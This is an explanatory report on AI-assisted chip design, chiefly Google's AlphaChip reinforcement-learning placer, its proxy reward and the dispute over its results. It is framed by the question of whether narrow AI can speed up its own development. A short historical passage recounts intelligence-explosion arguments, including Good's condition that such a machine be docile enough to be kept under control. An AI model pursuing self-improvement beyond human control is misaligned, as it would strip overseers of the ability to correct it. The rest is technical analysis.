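# AI in chip design and reinforcement learning, and what it implies for self-improvement before general intelligence

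## How AI could help build better AI: the question and its background

Engineers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to design parts of the chips that AI runs on, and to write and tune the software that trains it. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) described a learning system at Google that chose positions for the large memory blocks on a processor built for AI work. Companies that sell language models also use them to write code for the next generation. None of these systems has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the ability to do nearly all the intellectual work that skilled people do. The question is whether they can still speed up the development of more capable AI, and whether their success so far shows that they do.

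The second half is harder than it looks, because a machine can produce a better chip layout than a person and still have little effect on AI progress if layout was not the bottleneck.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of AI research to AI systems, and "recursive self-improvement" for the end point, where AI does all of the research without human involvement. Other writers use "recursive self-improvement" more loosely, for any process in which AI improves AI and the improved AI makes the next improvement. The looser sense is the useful one for systems short of general intelligence, since people still take part in all of them.

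*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes the design and manufacture of better chips in AI R&D wherever that work improves AI. It also records a disagreement about what automating AI R&D amounts to. Some observers see the early stages of a feedback loop, while others see better tools, similar to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Both groups can accept the same evidence about a chip or productivity gains without changing their views, because they disagree about what happens after the first gain.

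### The loop, link by link

The feedback loop runs like this:

better chip or program → more or cheaper computation → more capable model → next better chip or program

Suppose an AI tool helps engineers produce a chip that does 5% more work per dollar. A laboratory with a fixed budget can then put 5% more computation into its next training run. The extra computation may not make the resulting model noticeably more capable, and a more capable model may not be any better at designing chips. The initial gain can grow or shrink at each of these steps.

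The software route is shorter because it requires no new hardware. If an AI system rewrites a kernel (a small program that carries out one heavy computation on an AI chip) to run faster, the laboratory gets more computation from chips it already owns.

With narrow systems, the loop tends to break at the last step, where the better model would help design the next chip. Google's placement system is a neural network trained on chip layouts, and training a chatbot on the resulting processors does not make that network better at layouts. Cheaper computation would not have helped it much, since it already needed no more than six hours on sixteen graphics processors to adapt to a new block. Better chips therefore lead to better models, but those models usually don't improve the next chip unless people find a way to use them for that. Language models make this easier because they can write new kernels.

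Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, separates three feedback loops by what the AI improves, each with a different delay. In the software loop, the main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. In the chip technology loop, even after AI has designed a better chip, manufacturers must also bring the new technology into their factories and print a stock of chips, which takes many months. In the chip production loop, where AI and robots build more chips, new factories must be built first, which takes years.

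### How a chip gets made

How much time a design tool can save depends on which stage of the work it touches.

1. Architecture. Architects decide what the chip should do well, how much memory and how many arithmetic units it needs, and how data will move between them. They compare options using simulations and estimates. An accurate evaluation of a single option used to take months of human effort, according to Mirhoseini and colleagues, which ruled out trying many.
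2. RTL. Engineers write code at the register-transfer level (RTL). It specifies which values the circuit stores at each tick of its clock and how it computes the next ones.
3. Synthesis. Software translates the RTL into a netlist, the list of the circuit's components and the wires that join them. Most of the components are standard cells, which are small ready-made logic gates. A few are macros, large ready-made blocks such as memory arrays. Engineers set the targets for speed and size, then read the reports to see whether the software met them.
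4. Place-and-route. Engineers and their tools fix the position of every component and the path of every wire. The first part, floorplanning, consists mainly of deciding where the macros go. A designer places them by hand, waits up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate the result, and then accepts the layout, tries another, or asks the RTL engineers to change their code. This can go on for months.
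5. Verification. Engineers check that the design does what its specification requires. They simulate it on test programs and, for some properties, construct formal proofs. The work starts as soon as there is RTL to check and continues alongside the layout.
6. Tape-out. The team signs off the finished design and sends it to the manufacturer. Fixing a mistake after this point can mean paying for another round of manufacture.
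7. Manufacture. The factory builds up the circuit on silicon wafers, layer by layer, over a period of months. Engineers then test the finished chips.

Engineers judge the outcome by power, performance and area (PPA): how much electricity the chip draws, how fast it runs and how much silicon it takes up. Google's system does macro placement, one part of stage four. A tool like that can cut months of work at its own stage to hours, but the other six stages still take as long as before.

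### Reinforcement learning in one small example

Google trained its system with reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error with a numerical reward for the results. A toy version of the placement problem shows the parts of RL.

In a small example, the system places three blocks, A, then B, then C, on a board of four cells, two by two. One wire joins A to B and another joins B to C. A wire has length 1 between neighbouring cells and length 2 between diagonally opposite cells.

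The state is which blocks are on the board at a given moment, and where. An action is the choice of a free cell for the next block. The reward is zero until the last block is placed, then minus the total wire length, so shorter wiring scores higher. The policy is the rule the system uses to pick actions, written π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s.

At first the policy chooses at random. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to place the blocks. In 8 of them B sits next to both A and C, for a reward of −2. In the other 16 one of the wires runs diagonally, for a reward of −3. The average reward is about −2.67. After each batch of attempts, the training procedure makes the choices that led to above-average rewards slightly more probable and the others slightly less. Before long, without having been given a rule to do so, the policy puts B beside A and C beside B every time, and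 the average rises to −2.

A person could list all 24 layouts for a board this small, but listing every layout is impossible for a real chip. Mirhoseini and colleagues put the number of ways to arrange 1,000 groups of components on 1,000 cells at more than 10^2,500, compared with about 10^360 possible positions in the board game Go. The policy therefore has to apply what it learned from layouts it has tried to layouts it has never seen.

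RL also needs a fast way to score layouts, because training takes tens of thousands of attempts. At 72 hours each, 10,000 evaluations would take about 82 years if run one after another. Engineers therefore train on a proxy cost, which is a quick estimate of layout quality. The policy then learns to improve that estimate. In the toy example, if B overheats when it sits beside C, the policy will keep putting them side by side because the reward doesn't include heat.

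### Narrow, broad and general systems

A narrow system, at the opposite extreme from AGI, is built or trained for one kind of task. Google's placement network takes in a netlist and outputs positions on a grid. It cannot draft an email or even write the RTL for the chip it is arranging.

Today's language models fit neither description. The same model can write software, answer legal questions and suggest changes to a circuit. But people still do an important part of AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote most of the company's code and could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. The company wrote of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet". By November, AISI had reported that AI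 systems were proposing and testing their own ideas in some projects, while people still set the priorities and judged which results to follow up.

These broad models make it harder to tell whether AI can improve AI before it is generally intelligent. Suppose a language model makes a kernel run twice as fast. The task was narrow, but the model drew on wide knowledge of programming and hardware, and it is hard to say how much of that knowledge it needed. Engineers also often give such models one program to improve, an automatic test for errors and a single score. A broad model then does much the same job as a narrow optimiser, so its success is weak evidence about whether it could choose a research direction.

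"Before general intelligence" covers two situations. In the first, developers have only specialised tools such as the placement network. In the second, which is the situation in 2026, they have broad models that still fall short of AGI. A finding about the first may not apply to the second.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that AI could help build better AI predates any system that could test it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces it to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. It also credits the mathematician I. J. Good with describing, as early as 1959, what he later called an "intelligence explosion."

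The most quoted version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

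The argument assumes a machine that is better than everyone at everything, so it does not apply directly to a tool that arranges memory blocks. But the argument relies only on the machine's skill at designing machines, so it would also apply to a system with no other skill. It is an open question whether anything can be that good at design without being good at most other things.

Good also expected that, before ultraintelligence, the best intellectual feats would come from people and machines working in very close partnership, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. This describes an AI laboratory in the mid-2020s fairly well.

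Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky noted that many have since disputed this, and he framed the question in terms of returns, meaning how much further improvement a system gets from reinvesting its intelligence in itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" and asks what the "self" in it refers to. In a 2025 survey of 25 AI experts, all but two said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026).

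Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could speed up its own development without a general agent. Research and development consists of many tasks, and developers can automate them one at a time with specialised systems. As they do, AI technology improves faster. In his account, this improvement happens across the whole collection of tools and people, without any single machine rewriting itself, and a general agent is one possible product. If Drexler is right, narrow systems matter a great deal. But his model assumes nothing about how quickly or in what order developers automate the tasks, so it can't be used to predict whether the speed-up will be large.

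Two years later, Google's placement paper supplied a concrete case. Mirhoseini and colleagues ended their abstract with the belief that "more powerful AI-designed hardware will fuel advances in AI", in a symbiotic relationship between the two fields. Their experiments measured chip layouts and did not test this loop.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked readers of the forum LessWrong how much such tools would matter. In the post, *ML is now automating parts of chip R&D*, Kokotajlo guessed that they would not matter much. Better floorplans might give 10% more training computation per dollar in the first year, then 5%, then 2.5%, as engineers used up the easy gains. If the gains kept halving forever, they would compound to about 21%. Faster design would be welcome, but Kokotajlo suspected that the real bottleneck was chip production.

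An engineer with experience in physical design and processor verification thought even 10% was too generous, and doubted that better placement would make a chip 1% faster. Shorter wires have a limited effect on speed, and processors already do other work while they wait for data. The engineer thought the time saved was more promising, since layout tools commonly ran for a week and the teams working with them could include hundreds of people. But that time would probably go into more design work rather than an earlier release, because verification would take as long as before and the industry was used to a cycle of one to two years per product.

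Another respondent, who had worked on tools for checking hardware designs, argued that the main benefit would be custom hardware for new kinds of AI model. If automated design could deliver a specialised chip soon after researchers invented a new kind of network, the gain on that network might be tenfold to a thousandfold. As a precedent, the respondent cited Google's AI processors, which had outperformed the company's earlier hardware by a factor of 15 to 30. A critic objected that such gains come from devoting a larger share of a chip's transistors to useful arithmetic, and that this share cannot exceed 100%. The respondent largely agreed, and estimated that existing AI processors were within about a factor of four of the practical optimum for the work they already did.

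These were practitioners' estimates on a forum, not based on measurements, but they show what the disagreement is about. The low estimates are for a somewhat better version of a chip that engineers would have built anyway. The high estimates are for a chip that would otherwise have arrived years late or never, and they depend on automating far more than placement.

Another reply argued that once an industry runs on machine learning, a future AGI could take over the work simply by replacing the existing software. Kokotajlo was not convinced, because chip optimisation seemed to him like a job for narrow AI. He thought broad knowledge of the world would make a general system only marginally better at it than a narrow one trained on simulated chips.

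## How a learning system arranges the blocks of a chip

Google DeepMind named Google's placement system AlphaChip in 2024, in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. The system works on one block at a time. A block is a section of a chip, such as a memory controller, and contains up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells.

The number of possible layouts is the first difficulty. The earlier figure of more than 10^2,500 is 1,000!, since the first of 1,000 clusters can go in any of 1,000 cells, the second in any of 999 and so on. AlphaChip's own problem is smaller, because it chooses positions only for the macros and leaves the rest to a simpler method. Even so, 133 macros on a grid of 30 by 30 cells can go in about 10^388 ways, before ruling out overlaps. (Ariane, an open-source processor that researchers often use as a test case, has 133 macros in the version Google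 used.)

An engineer also cannot find the best spot for each macro separately, because moving one changes the length of every wire attached to it and takes space from its neighbours. A method that works on one block may fail on the next. Mirhoseini and colleagues compared the task to a game in which the pieces, the board and the conditions for winning change from one match to another.

### From netlist to layout

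Before the learning system starts, a program called hMETIS groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters, so that as few wires as possible run between clusters. A single cell is so small that its exact position hardly matters at this stage, and a few thousand clusters are much quicker to place.

Google's original procedure also used a rough placement from an earlier design step. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) found this in the code that Google released and pointed out in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* that the 2021 paper did not mention it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) explained in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Google had used the rough placement to even out the cluster sizes and had since stopped doing so.

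The software then lays a grid over the block, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average and at most 128 of each. AlphaChip places the macros on this grid one at a time, largest first, because a large macro might not fit once smaller ones have taken up the room. It orders macros of equal size by their wiring, which can help it learn to keep connected macros close together.

For each macro, the policy network gives every grid cell a probability. A cell is illegal if placing the macro there would overlap another macro or fill part of the grid beyond a set limit, which was 60% in the paper. The software sets the probabilities of illegal cells to zero, rescales the others and draws a cell at random. If three cells have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the second is illegal, the other two get about 0.71 and 0.29. Without this mask, the policy would have to produce thousands of useless layouts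 to learn that macros cannot overlap.

Once the macros are in place, a force-directed method positions the clusters of standard cells. It treats the wires as springs that pull connected components together, and it pushes overlapping components apart. In the released code, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, every cluster starts at the centre of the block. The program adds up the forces on each cluster, moves it a limited distance in the direction of the total force, and repeats, while the macros stay fixed. Goldie and colleagues now recommend DREAMPlace, a faster and better program, for this step.

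Only then does the system compute a reward, as in the three-block example.

When training ends, the software slightly shifts the macros in the best layout to line them up with the chip's power grid. A commercial tool then places the standard cells. For the first processor that Google designed this way, engineers also ran a short search that flipped macros, which AlphaChip could not do. The whole process took eight hours on average. Another company then did the detailed routing and wired the clock signal.

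### What the reward measures

The reward is the proxy cost with a minus sign in front of it:

R = −wirelength − λ·congestion − γ·density

The weights λ and γ set how much congestion and density count against wirelength. Both were 0.01 in the 2021 paper.

The wirelength term estimates how much wire the layout will need without working out any routes. A net is a set of connection points, or pins, that must be joined. The program draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the pins of a net and adds its width to its height. This sum is the half-perimeter wirelength.

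A net with pins at (1,1), (4,2) and (2,5) spans 1 to 4 horizontally and 1 to 5 vertically, so its rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, and its wirelength is 3 + 4 = 7. If the second pin moves to (2,2), the rectangle's width shrinks to 1 and the wirelength falls to 5. Google's version of this standard formula adds 1 to each width and height, which gives 9 and 7 instead. The extra amount is the same for every layout of a given netlist, so it never changes which layout scores better.

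For three pins, the half-perimeter equals the length of the shortest wire that runs only horizontally and vertically. With more pins the real wire is often longer, so the program multiplies the estimate by a factor that grows with the size of the net. It then adds up the estimates for all the nets.

Congestion measures how much of the wiring space a layout uses. The program gives each net a crude route, such as an L shape between two cells, and records the share of wiring space the route takes in each cell it crosses. It counts horizontal and vertical wires separately. The congestion score is the average over the most crowded 10% of cells, since one jammed area can make a design unroutable even if the rest is nearly empty. Density measures how full the cells are with components. In the code that Cheng and colleagues examined, the density score is the average over the fullest 10% of cells.

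The choice of weights strongly affects what the system learns. Cheng and colleagues reported a layout of one public test circuit with a wirelength of 0.098, a congestion of 2.331 and a density of 0.873, each on its own scale. With Google's published weights, cutting that layout's congestion by 10% raises the reward about a quarter as much as cutting its wirelength by 10%. With congestion and density both weighted at 0.5, as Google engineers recommended to Cheng and colleagues, the congestion cut raises the reward about twelve times as much as the wirelength cut. The released code used 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density. Mirhoseini and colleagues had tried several congestion weights on one block and found that 0.1 gave the best balance.

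None of the three terms measures power or speed directly, so AlphaChip relies on the tendency of shorter wires to use less power and carry signals sooner.

### How the network reads a circuit

A neural network works on lists of numbers, so AlphaChip first has to convert the netlist into numbers, using a method that also works for circuits it was not trained on. It does this with a graph neural network, which treats macros and clusters as points and the connections between them as lines.

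Each point starts with a list of 32 numbers computed from its type, width, height and position. The network then repeatedly recomputes the numbers for each line from those of the two points at its ends, and replaces each point's numbers with the average over its lines. If a macro connects to two clusters, its numbers reflect those clusters after the first round, and after the second they also reflect whatever the clusters connect to. Macros that handle the same stream of data may therefore end up with similar numbers. Mirhoseini and colleagues suggested that this is why AlphaChip tends to put such macros near each other.

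To find a network design that carried over from one circuit to another, the researchers first trained networks on an easier task, predicting the score of a finished layout. They generated 10,000 layouts, 2,000 for each of five blocks from Google's AI processors, and labelled each with the wirelength and congestion to be predicted. The layouts came from a simple policy at different points in its training, so they ranged from nearly random to fairly good. Comparing network designs this way took much less computation than training a full placement system for each one. The researchers then removed the trained network's last layer, which made the prediction, and used the rest as the front end of AlphaChip.

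### How the policy improves

The front end combines its description of the circuit so far, the macro to place next and some general facts about the block, such as how much wiring the manufacturing process allows. The policy network expands the result into a map of 128 by 128 cells, with a probability for each. The value network uses the same result to output a single number, its estimate of the reward the finished layout will get.

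This estimate replaces the average reward used for comparison in the three-block example. If the value network predicted a reward of −0.13 and the layout received −0.11, the choices that produced the layout were better than usual. The difference, here +0.02, is called the advantage, written A.

How far to raise or lower the probability of a choice in response is a delicate matter, because one lucky layout could pull the policy a long way in a bad direction. AlphaChip uses a common method called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits each change. It maximises the average of

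min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where r is the new probability of a choice divided by the old one, and ε is a small number. The clip function holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the policy used to pick a certain cell 10% of the time, a good result gives it a reason to raise that to 12%, but no reason to go further in the same update. After a bad result the incentive stops at 8%. The system then produces new layouts with the updated policy and repeats the process.

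In this training, a layout with 133 macros involves 133 choices but only one reward, which does not show which choices were mistakes. AlphaChip also cannot move a macro once it has placed it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) noted in *RollPlace* that a human designer can move any macro at any time, whereas a system that places macros in a fixed order has to work around its early errors, and the errors add up. Later systems addressed both problems. MaskPlace, for example, computes a reward after every macro, based on the wire that the macro adds. RollPlace starts from finished layouts and searches for better ones by moving selected macros.

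### Practice on earlier chips

The method described so far could run on a single block with an untrained policy. AlphaChip's main idea is that practice on some blocks should help with others, so the system practises on a collection of blocks, in a stage called pre-training, before it sees the one that engineers want to place.

Google's largest collection had 20 blocks. Pre-training took 48 hours on 20 workers, each with one graphics processor (GPU) and ten ordinary processors. Engineers can then apply the policy to a new block without further training (zero-shot use), which takes less than a second on one GPU. Or they can fine-tune it by continuing the training on the new block alone. Fine-tuning stopped early if the best result had not improved by at least 0.5% in two hours.

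Pre-training took 960 GPU-hours, and a full six-hour fine-tuning run on 16 workers took 96. A company pre-trains the model once and can reuse it for every block it designs afterwards.

On Ariane, a policy trained from scratch needed 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained one produced in six, according to Goldie and colleagues. Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020), in *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported that the pre-trained policy put the macros near the edges from the start and left an open space in the middle for the standard cells, which shortens the wires between them. The policy trained from scratch reached the same arrangement only after many hours.

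The variety of blocks used in pre-training also mattered. With only two blocks to practise on, the policy soon became too specialised, and its layouts for an unfamiliar block got worse as pre-training went on. Results were better with five blocks and better still with 20. All 20 came from Google's own AI processors, so the results are evidence that practice carries over between fairly similar designs, but they don't show how well the policy would do on a very different kind of chip.

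### Three other ways to place macros

Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, starts with a complete layout and keeps making small random changes to it. In Google's version, each change swaps two macros, shifts one to a neighbouring cell or flips one over. If the cost goes down, the program keeps the change. If the cost goes up, the program may still keep it, with probability

exp((old cost − new cost) / t)

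where t is called the temperature and falls as the search goes on. At a temperature of 0.001, the program accepts a change that raises the cost by 0.001 about 37% of the time. At 0.00001 it almost never does. The early tolerance lets the search escape from layouts that no single change can improve but that are still far from the best.

Annealing can optimise anything a program can score, including the proxy cost that AlphaChip uses. But it carries nothing over from one chip to the next. Each run also explores only one layout at a time, so engineers run many searches in parallel. Cheng and colleagues ran 320 for twelve and a half hours and kept the best result. Researchers still dispute whether AlphaChip does better than a well-tuned search of this kind.

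Analytical placers treat the layout as a physical system that settles into a state of low energy. They move all the components at once, standard cells included, so as to minimise

wirelength + λ·density penalty

A program called RePlAce treats each component as an electric charge proportional to its area. Crowded components repel each other and spread out, while the wirelength term pulls connected ones together. The program calculates which way to move each component to lower the combined penalty for wirelength and crowding, moves them all a little, and repeats.

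To find that direction, the program needs a cost that changes smoothly as components move. The half-perimeter formula does not, because it depends only on the outermost pins, and the outermost pin can switch from one to another. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BBOPlace-Bench*, give the usual substitute, which replaces the largest and smallest coordinates with weighted averages of all of them:

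width ≈ Σx·e^(x/s) / Σe^(x/s) − Σx·e^(−x/s) / Σe^(−x/s)

In the earlier example, the horizontal positions are 1, 4 and 2, so the true width is 3. The formula gives 2.28 when the smoothing parameter s is 1, and 2.83 when s is 0.5. A smaller s is more accurate, but it makes the formula's result change more abruptly as the positions change.

These programs are fast. *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) reports that DREAMPlace, which runs the calculation on a GPU, takes about 24 seconds per layout. But the programs can get stuck in a mediocre layout from which every small move looks worse. Because they only discourage overlaps, another program has to remove the ones that remain. Mirhoseini and colleagues reasonably objected in 2021 that such methods could not effectively optimise congestion or timing, because neither has a smooth formula. Researchers have since trained neural networks to supply smooth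 estimates of both.

Generative placers borrow from the technology behind image generators. They learn what good layouts look like and then turn random positions into a layout of that kind. *DiffPlace* (2025) argues for this approach over reinforcement learning because a generative model doesn't have to commit to macro positions one by one, so it can account for how they all depend on one another.

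Xie, Xue and colleagues built one of these systems in *FlowPlace* (2026). Real chip layouts are mostly secret, so they had to make their own training data, working backwards from layout to netlist. Their program first places macros of various sizes on an empty canvas, with a bias toward the edge, where human designers often put them. It then generates a netlist to suit the layout by connecting pins that are close together.

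During training, the program picks a point on the straight line between a macro's random starting point and its position in the finished layout. The network receives the macros' intermediate positions and the netlist, and learns to predict each macro's direction and distance from start to finish. For a macro that starts at (0.2, 0.8) and ends at (0.9, 0.9), the correct prediction is (0.7, 0.1) at every point on the line.

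To place a real circuit, FlowPlace scatters the macros at random, then moves them all at the same time in 20 to 50 steps. An earlier system, ChipDiffusion, needed 1,000. At each step, the program works out where the macros would end up if they kept moving in the same direction, shifts any that would overlap, and moves the macros toward the corrected positions. The finished layout therefore has no overlaps, and it takes seconds to produce.

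Xie and colleagues present this as a way to avoid proxy costs, since the network learns to imitate whole layouts instead of optimizing a score. But their synthetic training data contain similar assumptions. Generating netlists that connect nearby pins builds in the rule that wires should be short, and the preference for edges is a second rule, also chosen by hand. If those rules are wrong for some circuit, FlowPlace has no reward that could correct the error.

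### When a better score does not mean a better chip

All these methods depend on a stand-in for the quality of the finished chip, most commonly wirelength. Chen and Han tested how good a stand-in wirelength is. For each of ten circuits, they made 20 layouts by varying the settings of one placement program. They then ran each layout through the rest of the design process, including the detailed routing of every wire, and measured how far past its deadline the slowest signal arrived.

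They ranked the layouts by estimated wirelength and by final timing, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. The average was −0.03, and the correlation was negative for five of the ten circuits. Picking the layout with the shortest estimated wirelength gave no better timing than picking one at random.

One reason is that total wirelength counts every wire equally, but a chip's speed depends on its slowest path. A layout can shorten a thousand connections that had time to spare and still slow the chip by lengthening one on that path. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) gives another reason: the macro positions with the shortest estimated wires can leave so little room that the real wires have to take detours.

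The 200 layouts all came from the same program, so they were probably more alike than layouts in general, which makes any correlation harder to find. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because when Chen and Han ranked the same layouts after global routing, a stage that plans roughly where each wire will go, the correlation with the final timing was 0.86. The layouts differed enough to rank, and wirelength did not capture the difference. The result may still not carry over to every tool, since *EGGPlacer* (2026) found that how well estimated wirelength predicts the real length varies between placement programs, even when they use closely related formulas.

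AlphaChip's proxy cost also includes congestion and density, but the one direct test of it was not encouraging either. Cheng and colleagues compared the proxy costs of 15 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with their final measurements and found rank correlations of 0.26 for routed wire length, 0.20 for the delay of the slowest signal and 0.05 for power. Goldie and colleagues replied that the correlations were weak but positive, and that weak proxies are normal in machine learning. They also objected that the test used a single block in an old manufacturing process and excluded every layout with a proxy cost of 0.9 or more.

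That last objection has some merit. A score that separates bad layouts from decent ones can still fail to separate decent ones from excellent ones, and the test covered only the better layouts. But a trained system mostly produces layouts in that range. If the proxy score no longer tracks chip quality there, further training improves the score without improving the chip.

*See it to Place it* (2026) defends wirelength on different grounds. Long wires cause delay and use power, while the final timing also depends on many later steps unrelated to where the macros went. Many public test circuits also lack the technical data that a timing analysis needs. These are good reasons to use wirelength to compare placement methods in research, but they are less help to an engineer who needs the finished chip to run at a certain speed.

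Better measurements are too slow to use for training with reinforcement learning. In Chen and Han's tests, a full evaluation took 3.7 hours on average, and one that stopped after global routing took 0.20 hours. Mirhoseini and colleagues wanted a score within a few milliseconds.

To build their own system, PPAPlace, Chen and Han ran 5,000 layouts as far as global routing, which took about 63 hours with 16 processes in parallel. They then trained a neural network to predict timing from the positions of the components. The network gives a smooth estimate, so DREAMPlace can minimise it along with wirelength and density.

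The prediction is still a proxy, and it can fail in the same way. In one test, Chen and Han adjusted a layout step by step to improve its predicted timing. The real timing also improved for about 20 steps, but it got worse after step 22 because the layout no longer resembled the ones the network had trained on.

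## Does the learned method beat human designers and older algorithms?

In 2021 Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that AlphaChip needed less than six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". By 2024 Google called its layouts superhuman. Outside researchers have since run the released code on other circuits, and human designers, a commercial tool and even simulated annealing mostly did better than AlphaChip. The two sides tested different blocks and measured different things, so both sets of results could be accurate.

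### The 2021 comparison

The claim is based on tests of five blocks from Google's AI processors, called tensor processing units (TPUs). For each block, the researchers compared AlphaChip's layout with one by Google's engineers and one by RePlAce, the program that treats components as electric charges.

Two of the measures concern timing. Every signal on a chip has to arrive before a deadline set by the chip's clock. Worst negative slack is the most that any signal misses its deadline by, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Total negative slack is the lateness of all the late signals added together. If three signals miss their deadlines by 84, 50 and 10 picoseconds, the worst negative slack is 84 and the total is 144.

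The researchers also measured power, total wirelength, area, and horizontal and vertical wire congestion. Area can differ between layouts of the same block because the commercial tool enlarges some gates and adds others to speed up late signals. Lower is better on all seven measures. The table shows four of them, in the order engineers / AlphaChip / RePlAce.

| Block | Worst negative slack (ps) | Total negative slack (ns) | Power (W) | Wirelength (m) |
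|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 / 84 / 374 | 47.6 / 23.3 / 233.7 | 3.74 / 3.59 / 3.70 | 51.12 / 51.29 / 52.14 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 / 97 | 98.1 / 170 / 6.6 | 3.56 / 3.13 / 3.52 | 62.92 / 59.11 / 61.07 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 / 193 | 0.2 / 2.2 / 3.9 | 1.42 / 1.38 / 1.36 | 20.74 / 20.80 / 18.84 |
| 4 | 58 / 52 / 58 | 17.9 / 0.7 / 11.2 | 2.17 / 2.21 / 2.21 | 29.16 / 28.50 / 27.37 |
| 5 | 107 / 68 / 156 | 97.2 / 141.0 / 254.6 | 3.23 / 3.28 / 3.24 | 37.99 / 36.59 / 31.83 |

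On Block 1, signals in AlphaChip's layout were at most 84 picoseconds late, compared with 136 in the engineers' layout, but its wires were longer, at 51.29 metres against 51.12. On Block 2, AlphaChip's layout used 12% less power and 16% less area than the engineers', but its total negative slack was 73% worse.

AlphaChip beat the engineers on worst negative slack on all five blocks, on area on four, on power and wirelength on three each, and on total negative slack on two. It did worse on horizontal congestion on four blocks. Across all seven measures, it won 20 of 35 comparisons, lost 14 and tied one. RePlAce had worse worst negative slack than AlphaChip on every block, but its wires were shorter on three, including by 13% on Block 5.

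These results fit "superior or comparable" but fall well short of showing that the method generally beats human designers. Its strongest result is on worst negative slack, where it won all five comparisons. If each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen about 3% of the time, but with seven measures, the chance of winning all five comparisons on at least one of them is higher.

Timing is also noisy. Markov (2023), a chip-design researcher, pointed out in *The False Dawn* that a handful of paths often determine a chip's timing, so small changes to the macro positions can change it a lot. AlphaChip's reward does not include timing. Markov also objected that the AlphaChip paper did not report the human designers' skill or effort, and that it left simulated annealing out of this comparison.

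### What "superhuman" refers to

Google has since used AlphaChip layouts in several products. Goldie and colleagues list 10 in the TPU v5e, which taped out in August 2020, 15 in the v5p (September 2021) and 25 in Trillium (October 2022). In March 2024 Google adopted seven more for Axion, a general-purpose data-centre processor. MediaTek, a large chip designer, has adapted the method for its own chips.

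In 2024, Google DeepMind called these layouts superhuman, based on a comparison of their average wirelength with that of placements by Google's TPU engineers. AlphaChip's lead grew with each of the three TPU generations. But wirelength is part of the score that AlphaChip trains on, and in Chen and Han's tests it had almost no relation to the timing of the finished chip. The comparison is good evidence that AlphaChip became better than Google's engineers at shortening wires. It doesn't show that the chips ran faster or used less power as a result.

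Google's use of AlphaChip layouts in production is a different kind of evidence. Goldie and colleagues recall that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, even after AlphaChip was ahead on the metrics, because mistakes on a multi-billion-dollar project are expensive. Markov offered a less flattering explanation for this adoption in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He argued that companies often use their own tools even when better ones exist, and can do so safely on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed. That might explain a few blocks on one chip, but it is a strained explanation for an increase from 10 blocks to 25. Still, adoption only shows that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, and annealing or a commercial tool might have done as well on the same blocks.

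Goldie and colleagues report that in May 2020 Google compared AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial placers on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts by final quality without knowing where they came from, and seven other experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. It beat the other on 15, lost on one and tied on four. AlphaChip also came first more often than the human experts did, though Goldie and colleagues don't give the figures for that comparison.

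This is the strongest evidence in AlphaChip's favour, because the judges assessed final quality rather than a proxy for it and did not know which layout was which. Some may have recognised their own work, but that would hardly have helped AlphaChip. However, outsiders cannot check the results, because the blocks are secret and the licences for commercial tools forbid public comparisons.

### The first challenges

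The first challenge came in 2022 from a group of Google researchers and outside co-authors, including Markov. Their manuscript, "Stronger Baselines", argued that the original study had made annealing look weaker than it is. The group let Google's version of annealing change the layout in two more ways, started it from a better layout and gave both methods the same computing time.

According to Markov, the improved annealing usually reached a better proxy cost than AlphaChip, and did so faster. The tests covered 20 TPU blocks and 17 older public circuits. RePlAce also did much better on the public circuits when given the full netlist, as its designers intended, instead of clusters of cells. On one circuit its wirelength was 27.5, compared with 44.1 for AlphaChip, whose coarse grid forced many small macros apart. The group found that pre-training made little difference.

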